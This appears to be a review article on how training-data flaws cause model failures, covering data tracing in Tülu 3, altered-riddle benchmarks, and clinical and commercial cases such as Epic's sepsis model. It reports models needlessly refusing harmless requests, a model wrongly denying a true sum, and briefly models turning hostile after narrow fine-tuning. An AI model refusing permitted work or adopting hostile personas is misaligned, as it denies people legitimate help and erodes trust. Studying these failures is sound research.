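These percentages come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. Haiku's 100% in the last row means that it refused all 75 prompts left at the end of a search for refusals, not that it refuses every harmless request. The figures also don't rank the models fairly, because the attributes all came from Tülu 3's training prompts and the search probably suited that model best. Even a score of 0% doesn't rule out a failure. GPT-5.1 scored 0% for needless code, but Murray and colleagues also show it turning a list of plans for different kinds of weather into a Python program.

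However, the failures recurred when the team repeated and reworded the prompts. The team took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each in 20 ways and collected 100 replies to every version. Apart from the mathematics searches, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

Most of the tests left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to conversations in its own chat service. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the Claude models' failures much rarer, so people who use the Claude app probably see fewer of them. The tests also covered only the first reply in a conversation.

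### From a failure to the training examples

To look for causes, Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developer, the research institute Ai2, has released all of the model's post-training data. The team focused on supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data contained about 940,000 such replies.

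Their tracing tool, TURF, begins by having a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training reply. It sorts the descriptions of prompts into 25,000 clusters with similar meanings, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. Given a prompt that produced a bad reply, it then works backwards:

1. A language model that hasn't seen the rubric describes the bad reply in ten phrases. A second one, which has the rubric, picks the three phrases that best account for the failure.
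2. For each of these phrases, the tool finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training replies.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those replies and counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions appears.
4. It compares the clusters that match the failing prompt. The one with the highest count is the likely trigger.

In one case, a user asked for an explanation of mergesort, a method of sorting lists, in at most ten words and without code. The model gave a long answer with code. Among the 1,000 matches, "mentions a programming concept" appeared 847 times, "mentions Python" 312 times and "is in Korean" three times. The model had apparently learned to answer programming questions with code, whatever else the user asked for.

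TURF's counts don't adjust for how common a feature is overall. A feature shared by 80% of all training prompts would score about 800 for almost any reply. Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues used on sentence pairs, corrects for this. A high TURF count therefore suggests a possible cause to investigate but doesn't prove it.

### What Tülu 3 learned by accident

Some of the traced failures came from biased data. Tülu 3 sometimes answered questions containing formal words with code, even when the questions had nothing to do with programming. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single collection of coding exercises. Each exercise is fine on its own, but together they associate formal language with code much more closely than users do.

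Mathematical typesetting had a similar effect. One mathematics dataset, which makes up 6.8% of the examples, uses sympy, a Python package for algebra, in 65% of its replies. It also contains LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates the sympy replies it has to invent the package's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong. Later training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems did not remove this behavior.

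A third test changed the layout of questions. Tülu 3's training data include exercises in extracting information from a text, with headings such as "Context:" and an instruction to reply "yes" or "no". The team gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout, but without asking for a short answer. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving one word instead of working through the problem, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Answers from Qwen2-7B, which Alibaba trained on different data, hardly changed in length or accuracy, so the layout doesn't seem to make the questions harder in general. This is good evidence that Tülu 3's training caused the change. Nobody had planted a link between this layout and short answers, but the result resembles the link Shaib and colleagues planted between sentence patterns and subject areas.

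Other failures came from training examples that were too few and too narrow. Tülu 3 was trained on only 220 prompts about who made it, and it sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models too. The data also contain several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, from which Tülu 3 learned to refuse harmless questions about that phone rather than to protect confidential information. In both cases the data were incomplete because they did not show where the behaviour should stop.

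Some training examples were bad. In one, a parent wants to encourage a child to read, and the sample reply is a short story about a boy called Alex. The data contains many similar replies, and the finished model answered some simple questions with fiction about 8% of the time.

### Removing the examples

None of this proves the examples caused the failures, because a model can get the same habit from pretraining or other parts of the data. Murray and colleagues therefore changed the data and trained new models.

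The main test was of a dataset of about 11,000 prompts used to train Tülu 3 to disagree with users who are wrong. In about 250 of them, the user credits someone with an invention that wasn't theirs, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the sample reply denies the claim. The finished model also denied true claims phrased the same way. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

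The 250 examples fit two rules equally well. One is to deny false claims about inventions, and the other is to deny any claim phrased as "When did X invent Y?" None of the examples contains a true claim about an invention, so the minority group is empty and the second rule is never wrong in training.

The team varied the number of these denials and, separately, added correctly answered questions about true inventions. Models that had seen fewer denials or more true examples denied fewer true inventions, and they still rejected false ones more than 90% of the time, as intended. Since the team controlled the data, this shows that the examples caused much of the error. Leaving out the whole dataset on pushing back lowered the rate of wrong denials further, so its examples on other subjects had also contributed.

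A second test examined a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which ends many answers to two-part mathematics questions with "I hope it is correct". In the training data, 93% of the replies to such questions contain the phrase, and there are more than 100,000 of these examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. Models trained on a mix of replies with and without the phrase used it at a rate that depended on the proportions, as the theory of conflicting answers predicts.

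These experiments changed only the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the team did not repeat the later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In the released versions of Tülu 3, the later stages strengthened some accidental habits and weakened others, but did not generally remove them. Versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, trained on the same sample replies, all showed these habits to a significant degree, and the smallest showed them most consistently.

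Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a similar success with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Retraining OLMo 2 7B without the examples that Goodfire's method flagged significantly reduced an unwanted behaviour. Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, points out that such work requires the preference data, intermediate versions of the model and the training recipe, as well as the finished model.

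Haiku's denial that 5+8=13 may well have the same kind of cause, too many training examples in which the user was wrong. But Anthropic's training data are not public, so nobody outside the company can run the experiment that would settle it.

### Familiar problems with a detail changed

Claude Opus 4.5 made a stranger mistake in the same search. A parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, and the model treated the message as a riddle and replied that the boy was a donkey. Researchers have studied this kind of error for several years. They take a well-known problem, change a detail that alters the answer, and check whether the model still gives the original answer.

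Early versions of the idea, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now old. Counterfactual tasks change a rule that nearly all training examples follow. In 2023, Wu and colleagues found that models that could add in base 10 were much worse at adding in base 9. The statistician Colin Fraser published a series of slightly altered riddles that language models got wrong. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, changed the numbers in GSM8K's school math problems and sometimes added an irrelevant statement. Both changes lowered the scores of common models. An unfamiliar rule or a distracting statement can also make a problem harder, so a lower score alone doesn't show that a model was reciting.

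Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, avoided that difficulty by editing 97 well-known puzzles until the answers were obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour. That would require the numbers of two colours to differ by a multiple of 3, but no two do at the start, and each meeting changes the difference between any two by 0 or 3. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle is trivial, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

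The models did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions, often repeating steps from the harder solution. For 64 of the easy puzzles, the team also wrote a version with the same logic but a new story, such as one with football fans instead of chameleons. Every model did better with the new story. This suggests that the models could do the easy reasoning, and that the resemblance to a famous puzzle was part of why they failed. The tests included reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

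Two other studies from the same year found similar results. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested leading models on 158 simple Chinese problems, mostly at primary-school level, and on versions with one condition slightly changed. It reports that scores fell by about 60% on the changed versions. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best of 11 models were nearly perfect on the originals, but the models did significantly worse than people on the variants. Prompts that asked for more structured reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

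Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. One original concerns a cowboy who arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain except that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models answered each riddle ten times, and 100 people each answered three originals and three altered riddles:

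| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles. Performance fell least for Gemini 3.1 Pro and most for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 90.8% of the errors on these riddles, the model treated the riddle as having a trick when it had none.

To test whether the models had memorized the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original and had it continue the text. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version, as one would expect if the models were recalling answers.

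The prompt allowed only a one-sentence explanation, and none of the models used its extended reasoning mode. The models may have scored higher with more time to work through the riddle, although the results of Malek and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning would not have removed the problem in 2025 models.

### A recited answer or a fair guess?

A more charitable explanation is that the models treat "Monday" at the end of the cowboy riddle as a typing error, as a person who knows the riddle might, and answer the original riddle. If so, they have read the question properly and made a reasonable guess about what the writer meant.

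The comparison with people doesn't rule out the possibility that models suspect a mistake in the altered riddle. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, and someone who has never seen the original has no reason to suspect a mistake. The link with memory doesn't rule it out either, because a model has to know the original to recite it or to suspect an error. Nor do Malek and colleagues' new stories, because they have no famous original to be confused with.

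Some of the altered riddles were also odd questions. One asks how a horse on a five-metre rope managed to reach food three metres away. A reader might look for a trick simply because the wording implies that something needs explaining. The researchers accepted unexpected answers that made logical sense. In a different set of puzzles, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) found that people and weaker models had particular trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference beyond the literal words. It concludes that some apparent failures of language models reflect a sensitivity that people share.

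But a reader who suspects a typing error will often mention it, whereas Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe models that confidently gave the stock solution, or reasons that no longer fitted the puzzle. Researchers could test this directly by telling the model that the wording is intentional and seeing how many errors disappear.

Models also make similar mistakes on questions that are not altered versions of well-known ones, where a typing error is not a plausible explanation. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), researchers asked seven models with public parameters whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get a car cleaned. Six preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, although the car has to be there. When the researchers removed or contradicted the distance, every model moved towards driving. When they increased the distance, the six models switched to driving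 only at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models seem to have relied on the familiar rule that people walk short distances, and given too little weight to the purpose of the trip.

A related weakness appears in much newer models. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 mazes. They solved 11 and 7 respectively, more than any earlier model in the study. But a switch and a gate on the route hurt their performance more than that of the earlier models, and the study found that both failed by applying a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object. Because mazes are a very different task from riddles, this shows that the general kind of error persists, but not that these models would fail the cowboy test.

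Fascendini and colleagues consider another defence of the models, that nearly every riddle online contains a trick, so expecting one is statistically sound. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this question had one. Both points can be true, since a model can draw a sound conclusion from its training data and still overfit in the broad sense.

### When the training data are secret

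Outsiders can learn a lot about a model without seeing its training data. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question lists which factors influence which, along with some probabilities. Recent reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right, and many researchers have taken this as evidence that models can reason about causes.

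The team first looked for shortcuts in the questions. For some question types, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time. A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, scored 87% using only surface features of the text, so a high score doesn't require causal reasoning. Four open language models that had probably never seen CLADDER scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80%.

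Clarke and colleagues then deleted information that a formal solution needs. Removing the background and the statement of which factors influence which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities made the answer impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, another team's similar benchmark, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing.

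The researchers conclude that the models had most likely trained on CLADDER questions and learned their surface patterns. Nobody outside the companies can check what the models trained on, so that part of the conclusion is an inference from the many public copies of the data and the dates of the models. The deletion results also have other possible explanations. A model could have filled in the missing set-up with the most usual one, or guessed from everyday knowledge of the factors. The random forest, which had trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so some surface patterns evidently do carry over. That makes it harder to explain the leading models' CounterBench scores just by their having learned CLADDER's patterns. The tests give good reason to doubt that the benchmark measures causal reasoning, but they can't show what the models learned from.

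Researchers can also search a public corpus when a model's pretraining data is secret. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) did this for four models that had become hostile after narrow fine-tuning. It linked the internal features behind the behaviour to documents about villains, domination and the wish to do harm. This shows what kind of text activates those features, but not whether the models learned them from such text, because their actual pretraining data may differ from the public corpus.

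*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI used its access to its own models' training to trace a verbal habit that users and staff had noticed. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. The company later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It then compared answers to the same problems from training. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage that personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. Mentions then rose at nearly the same relative rate in replies without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples with the two words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

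An outsider could have counted the mentions of goblins, and perhaps connected them with the Nerdy personality, but could not have found the reward or the fine-tuning examples. OpenAI does not describe retraining a model with only that reward removed, so its evidence of cause is weaker than the evidence from Murray and colleagues' experiment with false inventions. It is still much stronger than what prompting alone could have provided.

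## Failures reported from systems in use

Companies that sell prediction models seldom publish their training data, but their customers can compare the predictions for real cases with what later happened. Researchers who run these field studies can rarely retrain the model on better data, so they usually have to infer why it failed. The best-documented cases come from medicine. Two of them, on pneumonia and COVID-19, involved research models rather than products, but the models were tested on real hospital scans.

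### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia and measured their performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

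| Training scans | New scans from the same source | Scans from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five outside scores were significantly lower than the score at the source. The other two were both from Indiana, which had only 39 scans with pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real drop there.

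The combined training data were biased because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans but only 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the scans with pneumonia and only 20% of those without. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai scan as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH scan has an AUC of 0.861, even though it uses no information about the lungs. A network could easily learn this rule. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. It often used the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left or right, but removing them would not have hidden the hospital, because most regions of a typical NIH scan were each enough to identify it.

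The combined model's score of 0.931 was misleading because it came largely from telling the two hospitals apart, which doesn't help when every case comes from the same hospital. Tested on each hospital separately, the model scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than these.

To test the cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients had pneumonia in every set, and only the split between the hospitals changed:

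| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | New scans from both hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is strong evidence that the skew inflated the score on scans from the training hospitals. It is weaker evidence that the skew made the models worse in Indiana, because the uncertainty ranges of the Indiana scores overlap.

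Training and using a model at one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used machines from different makers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the type of machine as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed the difference between the machines only when they looked through the images afterwards.

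### COVID-19 detectors and the source of the picture

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive scans from one source and all their negative scans from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network the same way. Its 408 positive scans came from a public collection of images found in scientific papers and on websites, and its negative scans came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. The data were both biased and incomplete, because they contained no healthy patients from the first source and no COVID-19 patients from the second.

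The network did well on new scans from the same collections but lost half of its predictive performance on scans from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish scans also did much worse on the other collections. The positive and negative Spanish scans came from one region but from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same problem, so excess capacity wasn't the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some scans labeled positive may have shown normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the team counted a scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

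The researchers then edited the scans. Swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative scan cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 in the positive scan and raised them about a millionfold in the negative one. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders in a negative scan to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive scans, raised the odds about 700-fold. These edits show that the network used markers and posture, but each example involved only one or two scans, so they don't measure how often such features determined its prediction.

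A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that posture differed between positive and negative scans in both of their datasets. They infer that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of disease, but they could not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on such shortcuts.

The way researchers assemble a dataset seems to affect whether it contains shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one image property. It found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review that found, a year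 into the pandemic, that COVID-19 imaging models were not fit for clinical use. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

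The study used an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. Of every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 180, but only about 22 of those involved sepsis, so it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the way Epic had labelled sepsis cases. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The label therefore recorded when staff recognised sepsis rather than when patients developed it, and cases that staff missed could be labelled healthy. These errors make the data contradictory, and because they follow a pattern, collecting more records would not average them out.

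The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an order predicts sepsis well in old records but makes a poor early warning. Researchers call this *label leakage*. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for it in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They scored the model on predictions made up to three points in a patient's stay. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders.

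| Predictions counted | Epic's model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Also before any order that suggested staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Predictions that Epic's model made before any such order were no better than guessing.

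Epic's model fell by 0.15, and the comparison model, which used no orders, fell by 0.09. Part of the drop occurred because records contain less information early in a stay. The larger drop in Epic's model suggests that it relied on clinicians' orders, but this leakage may explain less than half of its total drop.

Epic disputed both studies. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021), reports the company's response that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold and that hospitals must tune the model before use. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, about 7% of the hospitalisations with sepsis. The threshold affects the number of false alarms but not the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. After the second study, Epic told Becker's, a trade publication, that other organisations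 had reported that the model benefited patients. An alert with a poor AUC could still help, for instance by prompting staff to act on a suspicion sooner, and neither Michigan study measured whether patients did better.

Outside studies have measured AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the sepsis model, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Differences between hospitals can't be the only reason for this range, since Kamran and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.47, 0.62 and 0.87 at one hospital by changing only which predictions they counted.

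### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a set of decision trees, trained on each customer's own records with a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. In the largest outside test, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems:

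| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second row uses thresholds that catch 60% of sepsis cases. The second version was better at every site. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

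The improvement is consistent with Singh's diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the label was the cause, because Epic also changed the type of model and trained it locally. The comparison may also favour the new version. Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, and during the study only the second version was sending alerts. If an alert prompted staff to order both, it could help create the label that made it count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the accuracy, though sepsis rates at the four sites did not change after the switch.

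The newer label, the onset time set by Sepsis-3, is also a proxy. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that time. A model that predicts the onset time correctly can therefore still warn staff too late.

The new version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the evaluation left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a threshold chosen at one hospital may work badly at another. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first.

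### When cost stands in for need

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so many health systems use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

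The software did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's medical spending in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat patients.

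The software's training label was flawed because it recorded spending rather than health need. A more representative sample would not have corrected this, because even a perfect prediction of spending for every patient in the country would rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient whose care costs more. The data are accurate as a record of spending but contradictory as a record of health need, since patients with the same illnesses have different recorded spending. The software therefore had no overfitting problem in predicting spending, and the error appeared only when hospitals used its predictions to judge who was sick.

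Obermeyer and colleagues could test the cause directly. They trained three new models on the same patients by the same method and changed only the label:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
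| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding high-cost ones. This is the strongest evidence of causation for any commercial system described here.

The study's best-known figure comes from a different calculation, not from a trained model. The team replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

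Doctors corrected little of the bias. Patients' own doctors decided whether to enroll those who scored above the middle of the range, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Both figures are based on predictions from past records, so they don't show how many more patients later received care or whether it helped them.

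### Faces and CVs

Outside medicine, a well-known case of thin coverage involves products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of faces and 86.2% of another. To measure errors on the people such collections mostly leave out, they built a more balanced test set from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and used it to test three commercial products. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini published a retest of the same products.

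| Product | Error, lighter-skinned men | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, darker-skinned women (retest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The differences between groups are well established, but the cause is not. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the imbalance in public test collections and had no access to the companies' training data. Missing examples are a likely explanation, since a model trained on few images of darker-skinned women may learn signs of gender that don't hold for them. Lighting, camera settings or the design of the product could also have contributed. The retest shows that the companies could reduce the errors quickly, but not whether they did so by adding data. It also covered products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested. They misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of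 the darker-skinned women, respectively. These figures describe products from 2017 and 2018, not current ones.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is often cited alongside these studies, but the evidence is much weaker. Reuters reported in 2018, from unnamed people familiar with the project, that the company had trained a model on ten years of job applications, most of them from men, to rate applicants from one to five stars. It reportedly marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected those terms but could not rule out that the model would sort applicants by gender in other ways, and Amazon closed the project. The company said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

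Amazon released no data, error rates or description of the model, so outsiders can't check the account or identify the flaw. Past recruiters may have favoured men, which would make the labels an inaccurate record of ability. Another possibility is that recruiters were fair but few women applied, leaving too few examples to show how women's CVs relate to success. The reported behaviour fits both explanations, although each problem would need a different remedy.

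### Failures that nobody reports

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often models fail in use. Hospitals commonly install prediction tools without checking them on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues note, so failures can go unreported. A study that finds a large failure may also attract more attention than one that finds none. Zech and colleagues point out that a model can even score higher at a new hospital, for example if the labels there are more accurate.

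When a score does fall, several things have usually changed at once. Mount Sinai had sicker patients than NIH and looser labels, which counted a scan as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not say how much each contributed to the difference in pneumonia rates. They did isolate the effect of that difference on the models by using artificial training sets, and Obermeyer and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by using three models. DeGrave and colleagues also trained the same type of network on two collections of scans, but the collections differed in too many ways to isolate a single flaw. The reports described here on the sepsis, face-analysis and recruiting products include no comparison model that differs only in its training data.

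Each of these systems was built to make one narrow prediction, with a label that researchers could examine or at least reconstruct. A language model that summarises medical notes or screens job applications may have no such label, which makes it harder to trace an error to a particular flaw in its data.

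## Trials of remedies

Most studies of failures in deployed models can't show which flaw in the data was responsible, because nobody retrained the model without that flaw. Trials of remedies can help, since a change that targets one supposed cause and reduces the errors is evidence for that cause. The evidence is weaker when the remedy changes several things at once, or when researchers tuned it more carefully than the ordinary training they compare it with.

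### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest, instead of the average loss over all examples:

loss to minimise = largest value, over all groups, of the average loss within the group

The algorithm gives a group more weight while its loss is high. The developer must identify the shortcut in advance and label every training example with its group.

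Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared this method with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the shortcut was that words such as "never" suggest a contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples, which is 100% minus the worst-group error:

| Training | Dataset | Ordinary | Group DRO |
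|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Usual settings | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Usual settings | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Stopped early | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Stopped early | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

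Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) had little effect on CelebA and MultiNLI with the usual settings, because the networks fitted almost every training example. Upweighting fails on large networks for the same reason. Group DRO did much better when a regularisation penalty or early stopping kept the networks from memorising exceptions to the general pattern.

The same limits hurt ordinary training on the images, because a network that can't fit everything fits the large groups and gets the smallest one wrong. Comparing the two methods within a row can therefore exaggerate group DRO's benefit. On Waterbirds, group DRO gained 79 points over the 6.7% for ordinary training in the same row, but 26 points over ordinary training's best result of 60.0%. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower.

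### Retraining only the last layer

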